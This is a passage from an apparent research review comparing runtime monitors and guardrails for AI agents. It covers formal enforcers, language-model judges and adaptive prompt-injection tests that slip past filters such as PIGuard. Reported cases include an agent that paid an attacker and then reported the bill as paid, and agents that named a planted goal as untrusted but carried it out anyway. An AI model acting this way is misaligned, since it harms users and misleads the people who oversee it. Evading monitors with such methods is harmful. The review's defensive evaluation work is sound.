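| Agent-C | A formal enforcer, AgentSpec and a learned guardrail | Same tasks | Different runs; its own rules define a violation |
| Ray | 23 learned judges | Same items | No formal monitor in the experiments |

VIGIL, Soteria and Agent-C were each tested by their own developers, and each paper reports that its own system did best. This makes equal tuning and independent labels more important, though it doesn't make the results wrong. StepShield also compares its judges and pattern matcher on the same runs, but their false-positive rates were very different.

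### How VIGIL checks a rule

VIGIL enforces the written rules that come with "skills", which are reusable bundles of instructions, scripts and tools for an agent. It works in three stages:

1. A program turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and a shortened output.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the skill's written rules into a formal policy language. It may use only names and values that occur in the run.
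3. A solver called Z3 checks each rule against the events. If the run breaks a rule, VIGIL reports the event responsible.

Suppose the shop requires the owner to confirm an account before the agent pays it. In VIGIL's language, the rule would look roughly like this:

prec(pay ∧ account = x, confirm ∧ account = x)

"Prec" is short for precedence. Every event that matches the first pattern needs an earlier event that matches the second, and x must have the same value in both. For each payment e, the solver therefore checks:

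pay(e) → some earlier event e′ is a confirmation with account(e′) = account(e)

If the owner has confirmed only the account ending 2207, the payment to 9914 breaks the rule. By contrast, the approval rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested let any approval in a chain cover every later action.

The recorded events already fix every value in the formula, so the solver's task is simple enough for ordinary code. Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that most of VIGIL's accuracy comes from extracting the arguments and translating the rules. Detection fell from 95.8% to 63.9% without the extracted arguments, and to 90.3% without the structured format for translating rules.

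### Results on 152 selected runs

The main test has 72 runs that break a skill's rules and 80 that don't. The judge is Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that writes VIGIL's policies. It reads the whole trace and the skill's documentation, then gives a yes-or-no verdict. AgentSpec and the tool-permission system Progent check one proposed call at a time. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

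| Monitor | Violating runs flagged, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 (95.8%) | 8 (10.0%) | 92.6 |
| Judge | 48 (66.7%) | 5 (6.3%) | 76.8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 (47.2%) | 12 (15.0%) | 57.6 |
| Progent | 40 (55.6%) | 47 (58.8%) | 50.3 |
| A monitor that flags everything | 72 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 64.3 |

AgentSpec and Progent both have a lower F1 than a monitor that flags every run. Progent flagged a slightly larger share of the harmless runs than of the violating ones, so its alarms did not help distinguish violating runs from harmless ones on these cases.

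Their scores are weak evidence of how rule-based guardrails perform in general. Li and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, and when a policy depended on earlier events, they used the closest rule that checks only the pending call. A guardrail without memory of the run can't do well on such policies. Progent's false alarms arose instead because it received a list of permitted calls, and the skills' documentation rarely names every safe command.

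VIGIL has a higher detection rate than the judge, and the difference is too large to be chance. The 95% intervals are about 88% to 99% for VIGIL and 55% to 77% for the judge. Their false-positive rates are too close to tell apart with 80 harmless runs.

F1 exaggerates the difference between VIGIL and the judge when violations are rare. If 1% of runs broke a rule, VIGIL would catch many more violations than the judge, but their precision would be similar, at about 9% for VIGIL and 10% for the judge.

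The results also don't show which monitor is better at a strict false-positive rate. If VIGIL's alarms were dropped at random until only five false alarms remained, the same number as the judge's, it would catch about 43 violations, fewer than the judge's 48. If the judge flagged extra runs at random until it had three more false alarms, it would catch about 49, far fewer than VIGIL's 69. Both calculations assume the worst way of adjusting a monitor. A judge that gave a graded score instead of a yes or no would allow a proper comparison.

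The judge's prompt may also matter. On TraceSafe-Bench, asking one model a different question lowered its false-positive rate by 70 percentage points. Li and colleagues describe only one judge setup, but they built VIGIL's prompt, policy language and catalogue of common commands for this kind of task.

### How the runs were selected

Most of the material came from SkillsBench, a collection of over 4,000 runs in which agents use skills to do ordinary tasks. A language model searched it for runs where the skill's documentation contained an enforceable rule, and people then inspected the candidates. The rest came from Skill-Inject, which tests attacks hidden in skill files. Skill-Inject has no published recordings, so Li and colleagues ran its tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

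A run counted as a violation only if the trace showed both the rule and the events that broke it. Runs with ambiguous rules or too little evidence for a verdict were dropped. This makes the labels more reliable but removes cases that would be hard for a formal monitor, probably including those with rules such as "Tell suppliers nothing confidential."

The harmless runs are a random sample from the same sources. Some never triggered the relevant rule, and others had no rule that a trace could test. Those runs give a formal monitor few chances to raise a false alarm. The paper doesn't report how many people labelled the runs or how often they agreed.

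In this test, having the model write a formal rule worked much better than asking it for a verdict when a skill had a clear rule about the order of events or the values in them. The test doesn't show how often real policies contain such rules.

In a separate study, Li and colleagues tested VIGIL outside the selected set. They ran agents with published skills from companies including NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare, replacing outside command-line programs with harmless imitations. VIGIL raised alarms in 44 of 216 runs, and the researchers confirmed violations in 34 of them, a precision of 77%. In one confirmed violation, a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a program was out of date, but the agent continued after its version check failed to confirm a suitable version. The detection rate is unknown because the study doesn't report how many of the 172 runs without an alarm contained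 violations.

### A language model writes the formal policy

VIGIL's verdict is deterministic for a given policy, but a language model writes the policy and can get it wrong. In one false alarm, the skill restricted *bulk* calendar changes, but the model left out the word "bulk" when it wrote the policy. The solver applied that policy correctly and flagged an agent that had moved a single event.

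VIGIL therefore combines learned and formal parts. VIGIL and the judge both use Claude Opus 4.6, so the experiment compares two ways of using the same model. This is useful because a difference in the underlying model can't explain the result, but the experiment doesn't compare a monitor that uses a language model with one that doesn't.

The model that writes the policy also receives action names, argument values and samples of text from the run. Its instructions forbid it to classify the run, but it could still write a rule that fits what it has seen. For example, a rule that names account 9914 as forbidden would look formal, but by writing it the model would in effect have classified the run.

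Using the run's vocabulary would also make live enforcement harder. In the tests, the model wrote one policy for each recorded run. During a live run of the shop's agent, the vocabulary before step 4 would contain searches and lookups but no payment. To enforce a rule on payments, VIGIL would need to add the pending payment to the vocabulary and have the model write a new policy before the bank tool runs.

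That is possible, but the model call took 4.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.27 seconds for the solver. VIGIL would have to repeat the call whenever new actions or arguments appeared, and successive drafts might differ. The vocabulary levels off in long runs, so most of these calls would come early. Li and colleagues suggest storing a policy for each skill, which would remove most of the delay. A stored policy could still miss an action that no earlier run had used, and the reported accuracy figures don't cover this way of using VIGIL.

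Some violations also can't appear in the event record. In one run that VIGIL missed, a script deleted a source file without the required check on the new archive. The archive was written and the file deleted inside the script, so the trace contained only the call that started it.

### VIGIL on AgentDojo and SafeAgentBench

Li and colleagues also tested the monitors on AgentDojo and on SafeAgentBench, a collection of tasks for agents that act in physical environments. The totals below are calculated from the monitors' detection rates.

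| Monitor | AgentDojo: harmful flagged, of 300 | AgentDojo: harmless flagged, of 329 | F1 | SafeAgentBench: harmful flagged, of 248 | SafeAgentBench: harmless flagged, of 298 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 298 | 35 | 94.2 | 234 | 4 | 96.3 |
| Judge | 297 | 34 | 94.1 | 222 | 41 | 86.9 |
| AgentSpec | 290 | 41 | 91.9 | 231 | 2 | 96.0 |
| Progent | 285 | 49 | 89.9 | – | – | – |

On AgentDojo, VIGIL caught one more violation than the judge and raised one more false alarm. The difference of 0.1 in F1 is too small to support the paper's claim that VIGIL is the strongest system there. The near tie might be because Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the attacks both when judging the run and when writing the policy, but the results can't confirm this.

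On SafeAgentBench, the judge flagged 14% of the harmless runs and VIGIL flagged 1%. AgentSpec did about as well as VIGIL. Li and colleagues explain that most violations in these two collections are visible in a single action, such as a forbidden command. A simple rule is enough to catch these, and it was also more accurate than the judge on SafeAgentBench.

The paper doesn't define the harmless AgentDojo runs, but they are probably runs in which an attack failed. All 629 of AgentDojo's security cases contain a planted instruction, and 300 of 629 is 47.7%, close to the 48% attack success rate that Debenedetti and colleagues reported for the same GPT-4o agent.

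If so, the test has no runs without an attack, so it can't show how often VIGIL would interrupt ordinary work. It may also count correct alarms on failed attempts as false alarms, as can happen in sabotage tests labelled by outcome.

### Several test sets called AgentDojo

Other studies build quite different tests from the same benchmark.

| Test | What the monitor judges | Harmful cases | Harmless cases |
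|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | A recorded run | 300, probably successful attacks | 329, probably failed attacks |
| Kekatos and colleagues | A recorded run | 1,931 successful attacks | 123 runs described as having no attack |
| Ray, main static test | One instruction, with no tool call | 35 attacker goals | 97 user tasks |
| Ray, source test | A tool call and the source of its instruction | 123 with the instruction in a tool's output | The same 123 with the instruction from the user |

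VIGIL's language-model judge caught 99% of the harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 10%. The 23 judges in Ray's main static test were much weaker, with AUROCs from 0.660 to 0.858. Both tests used AgentDojo, but VIGIL's judge was given the whole run, while Ray's judges were given only a sentence or two describing a task. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models differ greatly in quality.

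Many attacker goals look harmful only to a reader who knows where the instruction came from. Ray found that models from seven developers agreed with one another more than with the labels. This suggests that the labels record where an instruction came from, while the models rate how risky it looks.

### Judges with and without the source

In the source test, Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo's task plans and made two versions of each, with the same call and text. The instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. The policy allowed the agent to act only on the user's instructions, so a good judge should give the tool-output version a higher risk score.

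| Judge | Unauthorised version scored higher | Tied | Authorised version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, used the source correctly in nearly every pair, so a learned monitor can check provenance if it is given the information clearly. This matters for comparisons with the provenance rule of Kekatos and colleagues. If the judge didn't receive the source as a separate field, its errors wouldn't show that learned monitors can't check provenance.

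A formal rule would score 123 out of 123 on this test, because the labels follow the same rule. The test is useful for checking whether a judge takes the source into account, but it would be a poor way to compare a judge with a formal monitor.

Ray also proves which policies a monitor can enforce exactly, given perfect answers to the questions in its rules. These include spending limits and bans on sending anything after the user withdraws access. A policy such as "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" depends on a judge to interpret the text, and using the judge's answer in a formal rule doesn't remove the judge's errors.

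### Blocking changes the comparison

In the main static test, Ray also tried to set each judge's threshold so that the judge would miss at most a chosen share of harmful items. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because the method needs at least 19 harmful examples before it can let anything through at that target. Each half of the data had only 17 or 18. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the harmful items but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

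Ray then placed judges in front of a live agent based on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Judge in front of the agent | Successful attacks, of 949 | Tool calls blocked | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The 3B judge stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the Workspace suite, no attack had succeeded without a judge, yet the 3B judge reduced completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge was much better at taking into account where an instruction came from in the paired test, but with its higher blocking threshold it didn't significantly reduce successful attacks in this one. A good result in one test doesn't guarantee a good result in another, even within the same paper.

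In a second set of 389 paired runs, the 7B judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Blocking one action can lead the agent to a different harmful action. Some of these changes are probably random variation, because repeating the undefended runs changed the number of successful attacks from 45 to 38.

Ray proves that recorded runs can't fully predict these effects. Two agents may behave identically when nothing blocks them, but after a block, one stops and the other tries a new violation. Any monitor will have the same detection and false-positive rates on both agents' recordings, but protecting the second agent requires more interventions. VIGIL's tests are replays, so they can't show whether its blocks would disrupt the agent less than the judge's.

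### Perfect conformance by definition

Agent-C and Soteria both report 100% conformance, meaning no run broke a rule. These results confirm that the software enforces its rules, but they aren't detection rates.

As the model writes each tool call, Agent-C checks it against a formal specification and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. Kamath and colleagues define a run as compliant if it satisfies the specification at every step. An enforcer designed to block every call that breaks the specification will therefore score 100% unless it has a bug.

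Suppose the shop's specification requires every payee to come from an earlier lookup but leaves out the €1,000 spending limit. The enforcer would score 100% on conformance even if every payment were for €5,000. The score can't reveal a missing rule because it counts only violations of the rules in the specification.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. With open-weight models, average conformance was 38% without a guardrail, 74% with the learned guardrail DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The first three figures show how often those agents broke the specification, but Agent-C's 100% was guaranteed in advance. Agent-C can also look up information that isn't in the trace, such as the original payment method for an order, so part of its advantage may come from having more information.

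Soteria adds a planner. Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan, and a program verifier checks whether the plan could break a rule. During the run, a monitor blocks any call that would break one, and the plan provides another way to finish the task. One rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after a check confirms that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it.

The tests cover airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and long tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking Soteria's rules, which lowers the success rates of the other systems but not Soteria's. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some of the rules and added others.

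Comparing task completion before deductions for violations is less circular. The table averages results across four language models. NeMo Guardrails uses a language-model judge, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC) check written rules.

| Guardrail | Airline: conforming / completed | Retail: conforming / completed | Toolathlon: conforming / completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 56% | 88% / 39% | 51% / 18% |
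| NeMo | 70% / 56% | 89% / 33% | 73% / 13% |
| AgentSpec | 77% / 57% | 89% / 36% | 64% / 15% |
| ABC | 70% / 54% | 89% / 32% | 68% / 16% |
| Soteria | 100% / 70% | 100% / 57% | 100% / 14% |

Soteria clearly helped agents complete airline and retail tasks. On Toolathlon, however, agents completed fewer tasks with it than without a guardrail. With Claude Opus 4.6, completion fell from 30.2% to 18.6%. The paper still reports an improvement, because only 11.6% of the unguarded agent's tasks were both complete and free of violations. Some of the lost tasks may have involved real harm and others only a harmless departure from a rule, but telling them apart would require independent labels.

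The planner makes it hard to attribute the gains to the monitor. Soteria also costs more on conversational tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and about $0.33 with the other guardrails. Formalising the rules took people a few hours per benchmark.

The results for NeMo, AgentSpec and ABC are useful because none of the three is the paper's own system. AgentSpec had the highest conformance of the three on airline tasks, and the NeMo judge had the highest on Toolathlon. On retail tasks, all three scored within a point of the baseline with no guardrail. Neither rules nor a judge had a consistent advantage, even though formal rules defined the violations.

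Conformance can also rise because an agent does less. With GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, AgentSpec reached 93% conformance, but the agent completed only 2.3% of its tasks.

### A simple check against language-model judges

Im's study avoids some of the circularity by using human labels. It uses 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench in which an agent helps an airline or retail customer. The benchmark's scoring compares the final database with a correct answer, while a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini reads the conversation and decides whether it went well.

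The two agreed on only 56% of the conversations. The judge gave the same verdict 98% of the time when asked twice, so its errors weren't random. It passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation in violation of the policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

Im also tested a simple rule-based check that compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one, regardless of the content of the change. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, and Im tested stronger judges on these.

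| Evaluator | Wrong decisions about changing data caught, of 53 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 | Forbidden changes missed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple check | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 34 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 51 | 40 | 0 |

Comparing the simple check with the judges on the 11 forbidden changes is misleading. Im counted a change as forbidden if human labelers had marked the decision wrong and the task didn't require a change. The simple check flags every unexpected change, so it was certain to catch all 11. It also gets the expected action from the benchmark's answer key, which the judges don't have. In the shop, this would be like telling the monitor in advance whether the owner's request should lead to a payment.

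The 53 wrong decisions allow a better comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught ten more than the simple check did, but it also wrongly flagged nine more correct conversations. Neither is clearly better, because they were not compared at the same false-positive rate. The simple check missed most errors in which the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one.

Adding the written policy made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter. It then caught nearly every wrong decision but failed 73% of the fully correct conversations. Adding the policy made almost no difference with GPT-4.1 mini. A fair comparison of two monitors therefore requires both the same policy and a prompt that specifies how strictly a judge should apply it.

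Im found a clear example of unequal information in a separate test of language-model checks that ran before each database change. The checker received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the checker couldn't confirm it and repeatedly rejected a valid request. Nearly 60% of the retail tool results were longer than the limit. A tester who saw only the final scores might have blamed the model for a mistake in the software that prepared its input.

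Judges may also perform poorly outside Im's setup. Im cites a study by Advani (2026) of 9,876 runs from the same benchmark, in which judges separated failed conversations from successful ones with an AUROC of at most 0.65. Advani proposed adding a lightweight detector. A fair comparison would also include such a detector, since a formal monitor that beats a poor judge might still do worse than a lightweight trained classifier.

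Human labels have limits too. Im and a colleague at the same organisation labelled the conversations. They agreed on task success in 84% of cases, but on policy compliance in only 65% at first and 74% after discussing the criteria and labelling again. Calling every conversation compliant would have matched the final labels about 69% of the time, and the benchmark's scoring, the simple check and the GPT-4.1 mini judge did no better. When people disagree this often about what a policy means, a comparison can't show which monitor applies it more accurately.

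## Results when the attacker adapts

Almost every test so far used static attacks, which the tester fixed before choosing the defence. A real attacker can watch an attempt fail and try again, and *AutoDojo* lets the attacker do this. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the classifier PIGuard stopped every static attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Systems that limit what the agent may do resisted adaptive attacks much better, though some also stopped the agent from finishing its work.

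### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Let s(x) be the share of cases in which a planted text x makes the agent carry out the attacker's goal. A static test measures a single text, x₀. An attacker who can try k more texts gets the best result among them all:

static rate = s(x₀)

adaptive rate = max{s(x₀), s(x₁), …, s(xₖ)}

The adaptive rate can't be lower than the static rate, because the attacker can always reuse x₀. The gap is largest for a defence that has learned to recognise x₀ and similar texts. It can reduce the static rate to zero and still let through a different text with the same goal.

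An adaptive rate describes the attacker as well as the defence, so a report has to disclose four things about the attacker.

| Disclosure | Why it matters | AutoDojo's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An attacker who knows the defence can aim at its weak point | Knows the general families of defence, but not which one is in place or what the user asked for |
| Feedback | Better feedback can make each attempt more useful | Learns only how many times each text succeeded |
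| Budget | More attempts can only raise the maximum | Six revisions for each target |
| Goal | Some goals are harder to achieve than others | The attacker goals that come with AgentDojo and AgentDyn |

*AutoDojo* varies some of these settings for PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. Attack success was 26.0% with two revisions and 30.8% with twelve. In the Travel suite, success rose from 8.6% to 15.7% when the attacker could tailor its text to each user task.

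When the attacker also received the classifier's scores and the reason for each failure, its overall success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The revised texts were better at getting past the classifier but worse at diverting the agent, so giving the attacker full information doesn't necessarily make a test harder. Still, according to *AutoDojo*, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2026) showed that well-resourced attackers with full knowledge can break most prompt-based and filter-based defences.

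### Ten defences on GPT-4o-mini

AutoDojo runs the defended agent live and has another language model revise the planted text between attempts. Each text has to work across all the user tasks that would lead the agent to read it, because an attacker seldom knows what the user will ask.

AutoDojo's main tests use AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites, which combine 57 user tasks with 21 attacker goals to make 389 cases. AutoDojo leaves out the Workspace suite because agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of its cases. AutoDojo reuses AgentDojo's tasks, so the scoring faults that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found may affect its utility figures too.

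| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warning before each tool result | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Markers around each tool result | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier that removes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
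| PIGuard | Classifier that removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that removes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model that removes planted instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Tool permissions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Initial plan, with a check on departures | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program and rules on data flow | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
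| ROPE | Check on where sensitive values came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

Some adaptive rates in the table are lower than the static ones, which the formula above rules out. This happens because AutoDojo reports results only for newly written texts, even when an existing text works better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the risk.

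By that measure, PIGuard cuts attack success roughly in half, from 58.6% to 28.0%. This protection is useful but much weaker than the static result suggests. In one Banking run, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that the attacker had altered. PIGuard removed most of the static attack, and the attack failed. It let the adaptive version through unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as paid.

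The number of successful attacks rose from 0 to 109 with PIGuard, from 49 to 130 with DataFilter and from 10 to 25 with DRIFT. AutoDojo ran each test case once, and many cases share an attacker goal, so DRIFT's increase on this model could partly be chance. But the rate of successful attacks against DRIFT also rose on the other four models in the main comparison.

The pattern was similar on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 6.6% to 14.8% for PIGuard, from 21.4% to 36.6% for DataFilter and from 3.6% to 7.7% for DRIFT.

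### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is easy to divert. *AutoDojo* also tests Gemini 2.5 Flash and three newer models, shown here with static success first and adaptive success second. (ROPE's rates for DeepSeek and Claude are calculated from its results by type of task.)

| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% / 8.7% | 22.6% / 16.5% | 0.3% / 1.8% |
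| Reminder | 0.8% / 2.1% | 4.9% / 5.9% | 0.0% / 1.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% / 5.1% | 0.0% / 10.5% | 0.0% / 0.8% |
| DataFilter | 0.8% / 4.6% | 2.3% / 14.7% | 0.0% / 1.5% |
| Progent | 1.8% / 1.5% | 2.8% / 4.6% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| DRIFT | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.3% / 2.8% | 0.3% / 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 1.8% / 1.8% | 0.8% / 0.5% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| ROPE | 0.5% / 1.8% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in only one of the 389 undefended cases. Nearly every defence therefore scores close to zero, whether or not it works, so the static attack can't be used to rank defences on this model. ProtectAI had a higher attack success rate (2.8%) than no defence. The adaptive attack succeeded in seven undefended cases, which is still too few to rank the defences.

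A defence can make more difference on the two other models. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, PIGuard again stops every static attack but lets 10.5% of adaptive attacks succeed. On GPT-5.4 mini, the filters also reduce usefulness too much for the protection they add. PIGuard lowers the attacker's best success rate from 8.7% to 5.1%, but the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack falls from 77% to 47%.

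The simple reminder did surprisingly well. On GPT-5.4 mini it brought attack success down to 2.1%, close to the rates for ROPE and CaMeL, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than without it. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash it lowered the best rate from 22.6% to 5.9% without reducing the number of completed tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks still succeeded in about 40% of cases. Newer models may be better at following such a warning, so a ranking of defences on an old model may not hold on a new one.

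In a smaller test on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model, static attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the undefended agent. PIGuard reduced that rate to zero, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Limiting actions and information flow

The filters and prompt-based defences all depend on how the planted text reads. The attacker controls that text and can keep changing it. Progent, CaMeL and ROPE check something else:

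- Progent's rule-based check blocks any call outside the tool permissions, which a language model derives from the user's task.
- CaMeL, besides fixing its program in advance, leaves the reading of outside data to a second language model that can't call tools. Before each call, it checks where the arguments came from against written policies.
- ROPE tracks the origin of each sensitive argument, such as a payee, and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content and not from the user.

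In the shop's attacked run, a text filter has to detect something wrong with the email. ROPE would instead check where account 9914 came from, which doesn't depend on how the email is worded. Its decision on the legitimate payment to 2207 would depend on whether its policy treats the shop's payment history as a trusted source, since the owner never typed that number.

DRIFT falls between the two approaches because it uses a language model to approve departures from its plan. Attack success against DRIFT at least doubled on every model, and *AutoDojo* suggests that its attacker made more progress against DRIFT because of this learned component. The explanation is plausible, though Progent also uses a language model during the run, and attack success against it changed less consistently.

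These results support checking actions and data flow, but this approach still depends on correct policies. ROPE stopped every attack in the Banking suite on the four models with detailed results, but in the Slack suite with GPT-4o-mini, 15.2% of static attacks and 11.4% of adaptive ones succeeded. CaMeL's only notable failures were in the Travel suite with GPT-5.4 mini, where static and adaptive attacks each succeeded 5.0% of the time. The equal rates suggest a gap in what the policies cover rather than in how CaMeL processes text.

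The attacker also had a disadvantage against Progent and DRIFT. To save money, the researchers developed the attacks while both defences used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their helper, then measured the results with GPT-4o instead. An attacker who could practise on the final system might do better. PIGuard and the other filters were the same in both stages, so the comparison somewhat favours Progent and DRIFT.

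The test also was not designed to corrupt the record that a data-flow check relies on. Corrupting that record eliminated nearly all the correct alarms from the first provenance rule of Kekatos and colleagues.

Four of AutoDojo's six developers also worked on ROPE, one of the best performers. Two of them also worked on PIGuard, which did badly, so there is no clear sign that they favoured their own systems. An independent test of ROPE would still be valuable.

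### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL has the lowest attack success rate overall, but also the largest loss of utility on four of the five models. On the fifth, GPT-5.4 mini, PIGuard reduced utility slightly more. Without an attack, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest drop was on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed 89.5% of tasks undefended and 38.6% with CaMeL.

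*AutoDojo* states that Progent and ROPE lower the score on user tasks by at most 7 points. This holds for the three models in its main text (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) but not for the others. Progent lowered the score by 10.6 points on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and ROPE lowered it by 10.5 on GPT-5.4 mini. ROPE's results for the separate suites imply a loss of about 16 points on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. With only 57 user tasks, four tasks amount to 7 points, so small gaps between defences mean little.

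Progent's modest cost also didn't carry over to AgentDyn.

| Defence on AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: adaptive attack success | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 59.1% | 36.7% | 50.5% |
| PIGuard | 25.0% | 14.8% | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 12.7% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 7.7% | 18.3% | 5.9% |
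| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.9% | 25.0% | 0.7% |

With Progent, the attacker reached their goal more often than the user did on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. ROPE had the lowest attack success on both models. It kept most of the agent's usefulness with GPT-4o-mini and about two thirds of it with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How precisely the user states the task

A defence can hold the agent to the user's request only if the request settles what the agent should do. *AutoDojo* sorts user tasks into three groups, which have close equivalents in the shop:

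- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, as in "Pay €480 to the account ending 2207."
- In a task with open details, the user gives the action but leaves something for the agent to look up, as in "Pay the March invoice from Halden Print."
- In a task with an open action, the user leaves the choice of action to outside content, as in "Do what the supplier's email asks."

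The table gives adaptive attack success on GPT-4o-mini in the three AgentDojo suites.

| Defence | Fully specified (127 cases) | Open details (238 cases) | Open action (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
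| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

Attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more of the task for the agent to decide, both with no defence and with a filter. If the user has asked the agent to follow the instructions in an email, a filter has little basis for deciding which of them are legitimate. Progent and DRIFT avoid much of this problem because, for many open-action tasks, they permit only tools that read data, but this may also block the action the user wanted.

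The evidence for open actions is thin, because the 24 cases come from just four user tasks. Differences between suites may also explain some of the apparent effect of a precise request. Travel, where attacks on the undefended agent succeeded least often, supplies 91 of the 127 fully specified cases and none of the open-action ones. Banking is the only suite with all three groups, and they rank in the same order there, but it has only one open-action task.

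AgentDyn has 12 open-action tasks. Its GitHub and Shopping suites follow the pattern, but Daily Life does not. In Daily Life, attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time in every group. The researchers found that agents in this suite took similar steps whatever the user had specified, so they encountered similar amounts of planted text.

Action limits don't remove all the risk either. With Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 24 open-action cases (20.8%), compared with under 4% in each of the other groups. A benchmark that reports only an average could hide this weakness, especially if most of its user requests are precise.

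### A second test on 40 cases

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, also compared static and adaptive attacks. They tested seven existing defences and their own, RETA, which trains the agent to check each action against the user's task. Across the existing defences and an undefended agent based on Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack on each had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Some defences, including PIGuard, had low attack success rates under static attacks but rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones.

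These two averages may overstate the effect of adaptation because they come from different sets of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran on 40 chosen because the undefended agent was already vulnerable in them.

Comparing defences within the 40 cases avoids this problem. The table's figures are averages over five static and six adaptive attacks, so they are lower than the figures for the most successful attack.

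| Defence, with Qwen3-4B | Static attack success, 420 cases | Adaptive attack success, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON, which compares the run with a hidden second run | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the agent | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA, which trains the agent | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The four defences look nearly the same under static attack. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard did no better than no defence, while MetaSecAlign cut attack success by more than half. This difference between defences is stronger evidence than the rise in attack success from static to adaptive attack, because every defence faced the same 40 cases.

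RETA did best, but He and colleagues developed it. In its worst result, three of 40 attacks succeeded (7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 20%). RETA's failures also matter for monitors that read an agent's reasoning. In some runs, the agent described the planted goal as untrusted and then carried it out anyway, so a monitor that trusted the explanation would have missed the attack.

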